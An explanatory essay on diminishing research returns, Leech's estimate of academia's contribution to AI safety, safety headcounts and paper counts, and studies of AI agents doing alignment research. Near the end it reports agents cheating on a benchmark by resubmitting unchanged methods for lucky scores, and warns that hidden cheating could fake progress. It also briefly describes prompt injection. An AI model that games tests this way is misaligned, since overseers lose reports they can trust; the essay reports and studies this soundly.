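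The economists Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers measure output in money for the whole economy. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, imagine that a country stops all research for one year and then resumes exactly where it left off. It saves a year's research spending, but every later improvement arrives a year late, so people are slightly poorer in every future year. The ratio of the benefits of research to its costs is:

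benefits / costs = (g / r) / (x / y)

Here g is the growth rate of income per person, x/y is the share of national income spent on research, and r is the discount rate (how much less people value a benefit for each year they wait). In the United States, g is about 1.8% and x/y is about 2.7%. With a discount rate of 5%, each dollar spent on research produces about $13 in benefits.

This calculation credits research and development with all growth in income per person. If half of that growth came from other sources, such as new businesses and practice on the job, the return would be about $6.70. Accounting for slow adoption of new technology would lower the estimate further, while including health benefits missing from national income would raise it. ITIF's *Each Dollar of R&D Investment in the United States Returns $5* (2021) gives a lower figure from an earlier version of the same work. These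 are all average returns. If the marginal return is about three quarters of the average, as in the patent data, and the average is $13, the next dollar would return about $10.

A return this high can coexist with the steep fall in research productivity across the American economy. Suppose a country's population and income per person both double, so its total income quadruples. If it still spends 2.7% of its income on research, that spending quadruples too. Researchers' wages have doubled, so the money pays for twice as many researchers. If growth stays at 1.8%, growth per researcher has halved, but that growth is worth four times as much money because the economy is four times as large. Each dollar of research therefore brings the same benefit as before.

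Jones and Summers treat both the growth rate and the share of income spent on research as roughly constant. As long as they are, research can become much less productive without becoming a worse investment. This reasoning also applies to physics discoveries that industry uses, since a larger economy gains more from them. It doesn't obviously apply to discoveries that people value only as knowledge. For example, an explanation of the cosmic microwave background doesn't become four times as valuable when national income quadruples.

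### Which results apply outside medicine?

The most convincing causal evidence comes from the comparisons at the NIH's funding line, the patent estimates and the study of funding gaps, which all concern American biomedicine. University research leads to products unusually directly in that field. Drug companies depend on patents and draw heavily on academic research, so a similar study of physics or mathematics would probably find far fewer patents per dollar.

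Fortin and Currie include chemistry and ecology, but only in Canada, and their study isn't designed to show cause and effect. Bertolotti and colleagues come closest to describing academia as a whole, because their survey covers every major field at American research universities, but it measures beliefs rather than results. Jones and Summers combine university and company research, so the return they estimate can't be attributed to academia alone.

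Evidence on physicists is especially thin. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that a Russian programme had no effect on medical researchers' output, and also reviews similar comparisons elsewhere. The largest gain in its review is in physics, where Bohmer and colleagues found that grant winners published about six more articles than rejected applicants. But the grants weren't awarded at random, so some of that difference may exist because the committee picked physicists who would have published more anyway.

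## How has the academic contribution to AI safety been estimated?

None of these studies of grants and researchers looks at AI safety. In July 2020 Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, published *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, which estimates what academics add to the field from a headcount and several guesses. Many people had chosen to work on AI safety partly because hardly anyone else did. In 2017 the careers charity 80,000 Hours had put the number of people working on it at fewer than 100 worldwide. Leech argued that such figures leave out university researchers who have other aims but whose results may still help.

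Leech separates these academics from the people who do directed safety work, which aims to make advanced AI systems safe. In 2020, directed researchers worked at places such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the safety teams of DeepMind and OpenAI. Perhaps a third of their work was done at universities, but Leech counts all of it as directed to avoid counting anyone twice. He asks how much the remaining academic work, which he calls adjacent, helps people control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what humans can.

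### Leech's model

Leech estimates that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists work on AI. He multiplies this number by SR, the share of their work that is relevant to safety:

SR = (C · CS · SL) + (S · SL)

C is the share of AI research aimed at making systems more capable, and S is the share aimed at making existing systems safe. CS is the fraction of capabilities research that also counts as short-term safety research. Robustness research counts as both, because a system that fails on noisy input is less safe and less useful. SL is the fraction of short-term safety research that also helps with AGI.

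Both terms contain SL, so the whole estimate is proportional to it. If making today's systems safe has nothing to do with making AGI safe, SL is zero and adjacent academics contribute nothing. Leech's main example of an overlap is transparency, which lets people see what a system has learned. Many academics were already working on it. The researcher Evan Hubinger had recently summarised 11 proposals for aligning AGI (giving it goals close enough to ours), and transparency was central to 6 of them.

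Suppose, only for illustration, that there are 90,000 academics, C is 0.9, CS is 0.05, S is 0.02 and SL is 0.1. The first term is then 0.0045 and the second is 0.002, so 0.65% of the work is relevant. That is equivalent to 585 researchers, 405 from capabilities research and 180 from short-term safety.

Leech then applies a discount of 80%, so adjacent academic work counts for a fifth as much as directed work. In the example, the 585 academics count as 117 directed researchers. Leech found 94 people who had posted since late 2018 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for directed researchers, and about 110 researchers in a review of the field's output in 2019. If there were 100 directed researchers, the academics would be doing slightly more than half of the useful work.

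### Why 80%?

Besides his caveat about falling returns in physics, Leech gives several reasons to discount the academic contribution to AI safety. Academics lose time to paperwork and communication. They have incentives to publish often, avoid long projects and conform. They tend to mention only the good effects of their work, and they publish everything by default, even if others could misuse it. Researchers also hadn't agreed on what the basic problems of AI safety were, and academics may be better at solving established problems than at finding the right ones.

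He chose 80% because it seemed very high, to show that academics would matter even then, and didn't derive it from any of this. He also left out academia's advantages. The directed field badly needed senior researchers who could train junior ones, and universities have many more of them. The average academic can influence government policy, hundreds of students, and colleagues' attitudes to safety. Academics can also get government funding on a scale that private donors can't match.

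The model also leaves out companies, other academic subjects and non-technical research. Leech concluded that academics could be contributing about as much as directed researchers, or at least within the same order of magnitude. He was confident that the contribution was notable but had little confidence in the numbers. After reading the replies, he wrote that the numbers were wrong but the argument was sound.

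Leech wanted a lower bound, and the omissions make his estimate more cautious. But it may not be a lower bound if his guesses are too high, and SL was a guess because nobody had measured it. He also estimated the total contribution, not the marginal return.

### How much does aiming at the problem matter?

In the replies to Leech's post, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave roughly a 30% chance that Leech was about right. He thought it more likely that alignment needs focused attention and that people with other aims rarely help with its core problems. He also doubted that academia's senior researchers gave it an advantage, because he thought most supervisors of academic safety research had little useful to say about long-term alignment. He credited directed work with about 70% of the total value, which he said implied a discount much larger than 80%.

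Suppose that 100 directed researchers contribute 100 units and that this is 70% of the total. The total is then about 143 units, of which academics contribute 43. The example has 585 relevant academics, so each contributes about 0.073 units, a discount of about 93% relative to a directed researcher.

This result depends on how many academics count as relevant. If only 214 did, each would contribute 0.2 units, and Shlegeris's 70% figure would match Leech's 80% discount exactly. Shlegeris and Leech could therefore agree about the discount and disagree only about how much academic work is relevant.

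The model can't separate these disagreements, because its result depends on SL multiplied by the fraction left after the discount. An SL of 0.1 with an 80% discount gives the same answer as an SL of 0.2 with a 90% discount. Leech hoped, but wasn't sure, that his overlap parameters already covered the loss from not trying to solve the problem. If they do, a reader who raises the discount for the same reason is counting the loss twice.

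Vojta Kovařík thought this loss was the main potential argument against the usefulness of academia. He wrote that someone's work on a relevant topic might be only 10% less useful if they didn't know that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but he wouldn't be too surprised if the loss were 98%. The 585 academics in the example would be equivalent to 527 directed researchers with a 10% loss and 12 with a 98% loss.

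If the loss is 98%, academics who started aiming at the problem would make their relevant work 50 times as useful. Persuading them to do so would then be one of the best things a directed researcher could do, and Kovařík didn't conclude that safety researchers should ignore academia.

Other replies questioned whether a headcount can measure a contribution at all. One commenter argued that directed work usually advances safety more than capabilities, whereas most academic AI research is neutral or advances capabilities more. This objection most affects the first term of Leech's formula, because 405 of the 585 researchers in the example come from capabilities work, and the formula includes what they add to safety but doesn't subtract any harm from making AI more powerful. Another commenter pointed out that some parts of safety can't replace one another. If a system has to be both robust and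 aligned, a thousand extra academics working on robustness won't make up for a shortage of people working on alignment.

Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, agreed with Leech's central point but noted that it applies to most causes. Another commenter gave the example of animal welfare, which few people would call well staffed just because thousands of academics study animals. Someone choosing between causes should lower their opinion of AI safety only if it gets more of this indirect help than the alternatives. Todd thought the effect would be larger for causes that appear very small, so AI safety probably looks less neglected relative to climate change. Leech replied that the absolute number still matters, because directed researchers should plan differently if thousands of capable people are about to join them.

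### Does academia's record support the estimate?

If academics contribute as much as directed researchers, they should have produced a lot of work that matters for alignment. Leech checked this by listing examples, including AIXI (2000), a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent, and inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers someone's goals from their behaviour. He also lists adversarial training, which improves a system by exposing it to inputs designed to make it fail.

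For comparison, Leech used Larks's review of directed safety work in 2019, which covered about 50 paper-sized pieces of research. He thought two of them were more significant than anything on his academic list. One described advanced AI as a collection of separate services, and the other examined how a trained system could end up pursuing goals of its own.

Shlegeris objected that this list counts against Leech. He counted nine academic contributions in two decades, while directed researchers had produced two better ones in a single year. Leech answered that the nine were only those he knew of, and that someone who knew more about AI could presumably find many more.

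The comparison is unfair to academia, because Larks searched the directed field thoroughly and Leech didn't search the academic one. But the few good examples on Leech's list show only that SL is above zero, which isn't enough to support his conclusion that academics contribute as much as directed researchers. Leech said the model would be far more useful if someone replaced the headcount with any measure of productivity on the real problem.

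### How many people work on AI safety now?

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety has the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers, twice as many as in 2022, and that policy, governance and advocacy have another 500. Roughly 130 of the technical researchers are in university groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. McAleese listed organisations and estimated the size of each from its website, its staff's LinkedIn profiles and its published work.

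One of these groups is the Stanford Center for AI Safety, to which McAleese assigns 20 people. Leech had used it as an example of adjacent work because it studied relevant topics without mentioning AGI or alignment. With an 80% discount, those 20 people count as four directed researchers in Leech's model, but as 20 in McAleese's list.

The estimate of 600 may be too low. A commenter noticed that McAleese had also raised his estimates for past years, and suggested that the true number was 50% to 100% higher because he was still missing people. McAleese replied that he had included more organisations, but also that his new method assumes each organisation has always been its current size. That assumption inflates the past estimates without implying that the current one is too low.

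McAleese's numbers for AI companies look especially small. He gives Anthropic 40 technical safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. According to *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous summary of Olson's column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), Olson counted about 373 people focused on making AI safe at those three companies and xAI, out of more than 11,000 staff. The summary notes that she did not define "safety", so her count may include people who work on policy or moderation. This second-hand count is weak evidence, but it suggests that McAleese missed many people.

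With 600 directed researchers instead of 100, the academics' 117 units would make up 16% of the total, down from 54%. But that comparison combines a count from 2025 with assumptions about academia in 2020, and academics have become much more interested in safety since then.

### How many papers do academics write on it?

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research, uses software to identify AI safety articles in a large database. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 English-language articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of AI research. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* extended the data to 2024. *AI safety* reported that American organisations contributed to 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the total, which implies a total of about 56,000. The same calculation with ETO's numbers for all AI research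 gives about 1.85 million articles, so safety made up about 3%.

ETO deliberately uses a very broad definition of safety, and its software makes mistakes. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, ETO trained the software on articles labelled by simple rules, such as the presence of certain keywords. ETO kept a rule if at least 74% of the articles the rule picked out in a test set were relevant.

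*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) uses a narrower definition that excludes fairness and general reliability. An AI model classified every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019, based on its title and abstract. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers a different set of conferences and counts ethics separately.

| Papers counted | Period | Safety papers | Share of all AI papers counted |
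|---|---|---|---|
| English-language AI articles, broad definition | 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% |
| English-language AI articles, broad definition | 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | about 3% |
| Major AI and AI ethics conferences | 2020 | 34 | 0.5% |
| Major AI and AI ethics conferences | 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| Three machine learning conferences | 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| Two of those three, before the third had met | 2026 | 999 | 8.3% |

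The estimate depends heavily on what counts as AI safety. *Whose Safety?* found 1,213 ethics papers in 2025, almost as many as safety papers, so counting them all would nearly double the total. Leech considered some research on algorithmic fairness relevant to alignment.

Academics probably write most of ETO's articles. Eight of the ten organisations with the most articles are universities or public research institutes, led by Carnegie Mellon University with 646. The ten companies with the most articles contributed to at most 1,787 between them, or about 3% of the total. Some articles lack affiliation data, and smaller companies contributed to a few more, but this is unlikely to change the conclusion.

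Companies do better than universities in citations. In ETO's data, Google's safety articles have about 200 citations each, compared with 90 for Carnegie Mellon's. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for work on safety and reliability than any of the major American universities it tracked. Leech asked for this kind of measure, but researchers may cite a company's paper because they use its models, and a citation doesn't show that a paper helped with AGI.

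ETO's numbers have only a small effect on the model. If S is 0.03 instead of 0.02, the number of relevant academics in the example rises from 585 to 675, or 135 after the discount. Matching 600 directed researchers would take 3,000 relevant academics before the discount. To reach that number, SL would have to be about 0.44, or the number of academics would have to be more than four times as large.

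The conference data raise a different problem for Leech's division. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a verified link to a safety organisation, training programme or funder on the list that *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The check misses around a tenth of affiliations, and the list includes some university researchers, such as those at Mila, an academic institute in Montreal. Even so, most of the new authors seem to come from outside the organisations that McAleese counted.

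Many of these authors chose to write about safety, so it makes little sense to discount their papers for not aiming at it. Any who are trying to make advanced AI safe belong with the directed researchers, and are missing from McAleese's count, while any who only want to stop current chatbots from giving dangerous answers belong in S. Titles and abstracts often don't show which goal an author has. The study doesn't score papers for relevance to existential risk, partly because AI models proved bad at judging it.

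### Has the safety field cut itself off from universities?

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes safety research as moving out of academia and into companies and non-profits, which seems to contradict the conference data. But much of what safety organisations produce never reaches a conference, and their researchers often post results as preprints or on LessWrong, an online forum. According to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, researchers outside academia say they don't publish in the usual academic venues because they already work with everyone they want to talk to, don't know how to write machine learning papers, and are too busy. Academics can therefore dominate the conferences even if companies and non-profits do most of the directed work.

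Universities have serious handicaps. Training one of the most advanced models in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, and academics often can't examine the companies' best models. The average PhD student in computer science earns about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a long wait for anyone who expects AGI within two years. Leech also said his estimate was extremely sensitive to when AGI arrives.

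Transformer also reports problems outside academia. A former OpenAI employee said policy, legal and communications staff checked papers for anything unflattering, which discouraged some projects from the start. Many non-profits depend on a small circle of donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. (The largest of these donors is also Transformer's main funder.) Researchers at these non-profits often live and socialise together. Academics complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, reinvent existing methods because they don't read the academic literature.

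These criticisms affect the discount because the discount compares academics with directed researchers. Leech marked academics down partly for conformity and for hiding the bad effects of their work. If directed researchers also follow their funders' favourite ideas, or can't publish results that embarrass their employers, those faults justify a smaller discount than he assumed, though the discount for not aiming at the problem would still apply.

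*The role of academia in AI Safety*, an earlier forum post, argues that academics would be good at safety work if someone broke it into concrete problems. One commenter proposed that directed researchers should set the problems and leave academics to solve them. Another replied that mechanistic interpretability had been well defined for at least two years, yet a disproportionate share of the progress had come from outside universities. A third pointed out that academics had invented SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for explaining a system's decisions.

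Whether SHAP and LIME count as safety research depends on what interpretability is for. They estimate how much each part of an input affected a decision, but they don't explain how the system works inside. In the replies to Leech, a commenter who deploys AI in hospitals guessed that over 90% of research on explaining AI has very little value for understanding how models work, and so none for preventing an existential catastrophe. Two people who accept the same list of academic papers can therefore disagree completely about SL.

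Money for academic safety research also doesn't necessarily pay for work on alignment. A commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety* suspected that a university given a new professorship in AGI safety would let its researchers continue their existing work and mention "AGI safety" in its press releases. He thought a grant for a specific project was safer, because the funder could judge it like any other proposal.

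In 2023, *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* predicted that academic safety research would grow faster than other safety research, and the conference data broadly fit that prediction. A sceptical commenter expected most of the new work to address near-term safety and miss the main problem, but thought academia was so large that perhaps 0.05% of its output could still prove critical. That share of ETO's 56,000 articles would be 28 critical papers in six years. Directed researchers would still have to find those papers, and the commenter suggested building a system to do that.

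## Are returns already falling in AI and AI safety research?

How much another safety researcher adds depends partly on whether earlier researchers have made the easy discoveries. This is hard to judge for AI safety, which has no agreed measure of progress. AI research as a whole is easier to judge, because researchers can estimate how much computing power it takes to reach a given result.

### Algorithmic efficiency

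Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power, or compute, needed to train an AI model to a fixed standard, so a method that needs a third of the compute triples efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means that efficiency multiplied by about 2.5 each year.

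Researchers usually can't observe efficiency directly for the newest models. They estimate how much of the improvement in a model's abilities came from extra compute and credit the rest to better algorithms. Economists calculate total factor productivity similarly, and both methods count anything left out of the calculation as progress. In AI, better training data is probably a large part of what is left out. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data.

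They also list several estimates of how fast efficiency grows. The last column of the table shows the ratio of this growth to the growth of research input, both in logarithms, assuming that input triples every year.

| What the estimate covers | Growth in efficiency per year | Ratio to growth in input |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of training (2024 estimate) | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of training (2025 estimate) | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
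| All stages of training (2026 estimate) | 10 times | 2.1 |
| First stage, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| First stage, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |

The estimates for all stages differ widely, and companies have published little about the compute behind their models since 2024. The last two rows come from Gundlach and colleagues, who found that many improvements work better in large models than in small ones. Some of the apparent progress in algorithms therefore depended on models getting bigger. If models stopped growing, progress in algorithms could slow even if researchers stayed as inventive.

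### Does each AI researcher add less?

Cunningham and colleagues assume that research input and efficiency each triple every year. The number of staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold.

If research input triples every year and efficiency keeps growing at the same rate, research productivity, measured as percentage growth in efficiency per unit of input, falls by two thirds every year. For computer chips, a fall of that size took about 16 years. But research input has grown much faster in AI than it did in chips, so the faster fall doesn't show that AI discoveries are getting harder more quickly.

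The ratio in the table accounts for growth in input. If both growth rates are steady, it equals λ/β, the crowding exponent divided by the difficulty exponent. The ratio is about 1 for AI, compared with Bloom and colleagues' estimates of about 0.3 for the American economy and 5 for chips. If λ is 1, then β is also about 1, and each unit of input adds about the same absolute amount of efficiency as before. With the estimates in the table, β could range from about 0.5 to 2.7. So percentage returns are falling, but it is unclear whether absolute returns are too.

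The input is also uncertain. Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI models that help with research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Total input may now be more than tripling each year. If it is, and progress has not sped up to match, the ratio is lower than 1.

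We can't infer from this ratio what one more researcher would add, because staff and chips have grown together. About 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If researchers mostly wait for experiments to finish, hiring another without buying more chips won't help much. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far researchers can replace experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive.

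### Fitting the production function

Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* describes Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 master's thesis on research in branches of machine learning. Besiroglu measured research effort by counting paper authors, and measured progress with standard tests, including 56 for computer vision. In computer vision, effort rose about tenfold but progress did not visibly speed up, so improvement per researcher fell. He found the same pattern in language processing and in machine learning on graphs.

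Some of this decline could come from the tests having a maximum score. If a program already identifies 98% of the images in a fixed set correctly, researchers can improve its score by at most two percentage points, however good their ideas are. Algorithmic efficiency doesn't have this problem, because it measures the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, which keeps falling.

Besiroglu later used efficiency in his work with Ege Erdil and Anson Ho. Their best data were for Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers have improved continually. They compared its efficiency between 2013 and 2024 with the number of tests its developers ran each day. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, so λ/β is about 0.8. With that λ, doubling the number of daily tests speeds up progress by only 31%.

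Dividing the growth rate of Stockfish's efficiency by the growth rate of the tests would have given a ratio of 2.4, about three times the fitted estimate. Cunningham and colleagues' ratio of 1 for AI comes from this simpler method, so it could be off by a similar factor. The fitted estimate is also uncertain, because developers may run more tests when they expect to make progress, in which case the expected progress would cause the rise in testing rather than result from it.

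For four other areas of software, Erdil and colleagues knew only the average rate of progress over a period. They combined that rate with the number of authors publishing in each area and initial assumptions about λ and β.

| Area | Time for efficiency to double | Median estimate of λ/β | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
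| Programs for solving logic problems | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

The first two areas are in AI, and both have a median β very close to 1. This agrees with the rough calculation from Cunningham and colleagues' figures, but the agreement is weak evidence because Erdil and colleagues' initial assumptions also had a median β of 1, and one observation per area could hardly change it. The 90% ranges for β run from about 0.2 to 4. The assumptions also required β to be above zero, so the method couldn't have shown that ideas were getting easier to find.

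The Effective Altruism Forum post *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?* finds evidence that the burden of knowledge is growing in AI research. It adds that growing resources could make up for this, and that a sufficiently advanced AI might not face the same burden.

### What would count as progress in AI safety?

For AI safety, the easiest measure to collect is the number of papers, which has risen about a hundredfold at leading machine learning conferences since 2019. As in other sciences, falling returns might not show up in this number.

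AI writing tools make paper counts an even worse measure of productivity. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 2.1 million preprints which found that output rose by 24% to 89% among researchers who used language models, depending on field and background. It also cites a study of 41 million natural science papers, which found that researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, but the range of topics studied shrank by nearly 5%. Neither study is about AI safety, but safety researchers use the same tools.

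Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or situations, come closer to what safety researchers want to know. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, measure the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If a model behaves well in 40% of situations and a new training method raises this to 70%, the method closes half the gap to 100%. Falling returns would mean that each further improvement takes more work.

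Here too, whether returns are falling depends on the units. Suppose researchers raise the share of situations in which a model behaves well from 40% to 70% in one year and from 70% to 85% the next, with equal effort. Returns have halved if they are measured in percentage points, since the gain fell from 30 points to 15. But the share of situations in which the model behaves badly halved each year, from 60% to 30% and then to 15%, so returns are constant if they are measured by the proportional reduction in bad behavior.

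Benchmarks also cover only the failures that someone knows how to test for. When models do well, researchers write harder tests, so scores from different years are no longer comparable. A better score may also reflect a more capable model rather than better safety research.

Experts could judge progress directly by comparing discoveries, as physicists did with Nobel-winning ones. If safety experts rated recent discoveries no higher than older ones even though the field had grown, that would suggest returns per researcher had fallen.

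But experts in AI safety disagree about which problems matter, and can be wrong about whether someone has solved one. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that research by AI systems could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor the systems notice. Experts could then report steady progress even if nobody was getting closer to a solution.

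### A young field with hard problems

AI safety has had very little research compared with mature sciences. If the number of technical researchers grew smoothly from about 100 in 2017 to 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025, they did about 2,600 researcher-years of directed work. With 600 researchers, the field would double that total in little more than four years. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of total effort brings the same progress, so a small field can still advance quickly.

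New AI systems also create new research problems, some of which are probably easy. In a prompt injection attack, for example, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI system reads. Few people had reason to study this before AI systems started reading web pages and acting on what they found. New problems like this are similar to the caves of mushrooms in Alexander's foraging model, except that AI companies keep creating more of them.

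The opposite view is that the central problems of AI safety were hard from the start. These include supervising a system whose work people can't easily check, known as scalable oversight, and getting a model to reveal what it knows when its answers might be misleading. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research includes many vague tasks for which it is hard to tell good work from bad.

If this is right, researchers working on those problems may have achieved little from the beginning, in which case returns haven't fallen. Suppose one of the problems takes at least 20,000 researcher-years to solve. After 2,600 researcher-years it would still be unsolved, and one more wouldn't change that. A funder would see few results, as in an exhausted field, even though each year of work brings the solution closer.

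Both views may be true of different parts of the field. Researchers could be finding easy ways to stop chatbots from giving dangerous answers while making little progress on supervising systems more capable than people. Benchmarks would mostly record the easy successes. Once those ran out, measured returns would fall, even though the central problems had not become harder.

### AI systems that work on alignment

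AI systems have started to do research, and developers can add many copies of one far more quickly than they can train new researchers. Chen and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, where two of the three researchers worked or held a fellowship.

The agents tried to correct ten alignment failures, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, leaking private information and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour and used the score to choose what to try next. The rules barred them from copying a stronger model's answers or training on the benchmark questions. A separate check rejected methods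 that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

For all ten failures, the agents' top-ranked methods also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Models trained with these methods also did better than the untrained models in almost all of the longer, open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

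Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years of experience in technical AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. No human idea for three of the failures improved on the original model without damaging its other abilities. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, so five of them working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, not counting the hardware for training models, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time.

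Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers never saw their scores and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. When scores are partly random, the best of many attempts tends to look better than it is. Researchers at leading companies might also have done better, with more time and stronger incentives.

The experiment is more convincing as evidence that many attempts are now cheap. Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no clear difference, so an extra human idea added little here. But all the agents read earlier human research. When Chen and colleagues removed that step in a test on one failure, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%, though they ran each version only once.

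In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an alignment test, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the test covered only the same ten failures.

A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often, they had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. This is a small share, but agents that hid their cheating better could make a benchmark show progress that hadn't happened.

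### Questions without a score

Research on open questions went much worse. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of AI use and hardware for experiments. The researchers who had written the papers then reviewed the agent's results as if for the conference.

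The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed sensible hypotheses that resembled the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that.

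AI reviewers also pointed out many of the problems that the authors later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of their AI budget unspent, so more money probably wouldn't have helped.

Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But a second run on one question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better.

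The main agents in this study also used Claude Opus 4.8, so the different outcomes probably have more to do with the tasks than with the model. Chen and colleagues' agents could try a method, see a score within about an hour and try again. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide what evidence would answer the question and notice when an approach had failed. Mathematics also allows quick checking when a computer can verify a proof, which may be one reason AI has done well there. Safety research includes both kinds of task, and the problems that Bowkis and colleagues worry about lack a reliable score.

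### Can AI outrun the rising difficulty?

If AI makes researchers more productive, they can build better AI, which makes them more productive again. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this loop would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure a model's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.

Suppose that efficiency triples. On past trends, this has the same effect as tripling training compute, and adds about seven points to the index. If λ and β are both 1, the next percentage gain in efficiency is now three times as hard, so the better models have to triple the effective amount of research to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. That is an increase of about 15% for each of the seven points.

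Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual increase has been about 9% per point. Staff at Anthropic reported in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. Early in 2025, when the best comparable model scored 16 points lower, there was no clear evidence of any gain. An increase of 9% per point compounds to a factor of four over 16 points. At this rate, seven more points would multiply research effort by about 1.9, well short of three. Without more people or chips, efficiency would then grow at roughly 60% of its previous rate.

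Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think that the staff overestimated their gains, and technical workers in another survey reported being only 1.4 to 2 times as productive. A doubling of productivity would mean an increase of about 4% per point. But the benefit per point seems to be growing, so Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

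The 15% threshold also assumes a ratio of 1 between growth in efficiency and growth in input. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and input threefold, the ratio is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. AI would then already be more than offsetting the rising difficulty of research, if the staff estimated their productivity correctly. With the lowest ratio in the table, the threshold would be about 40%. The available data aren't enough to determine whether AI is offsetting the difficulty.

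The effect may also be temporary if AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two steps, each using 50 units of compute. If AI makes the first step a hundred times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. Further improvements to that step can save at most another 0.5 units, so later progress depends on the second step. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect spurts of growth that slow when they reach a part of the work that AI can't yet improve.

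They think an acceleration is more likely in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, than in research that depends on judgement. Chen and colleagues have a similar worry about alignment. They think it may improve more slowly than AI's abilities, because some serious failures may appear only when an AI system works for days, which makes each experiment slow.

If so, agents could soon correct most of the failures that have good benchmarks, and another person working on those failures would add very little. A person who could make progress on problems without a reliable score might add more than before, because those problems would be limiting progress in the rest of the field.

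## Do falling returns in physics justify a larger discount on academic safety work?

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* mentions physics only once, near the end, where Leech warns that his estimate may not move readers who already think academia is very inefficient. As an example of that inefficiency, he gives "the dramatically diminishing return on inputs in mature fields like physics."

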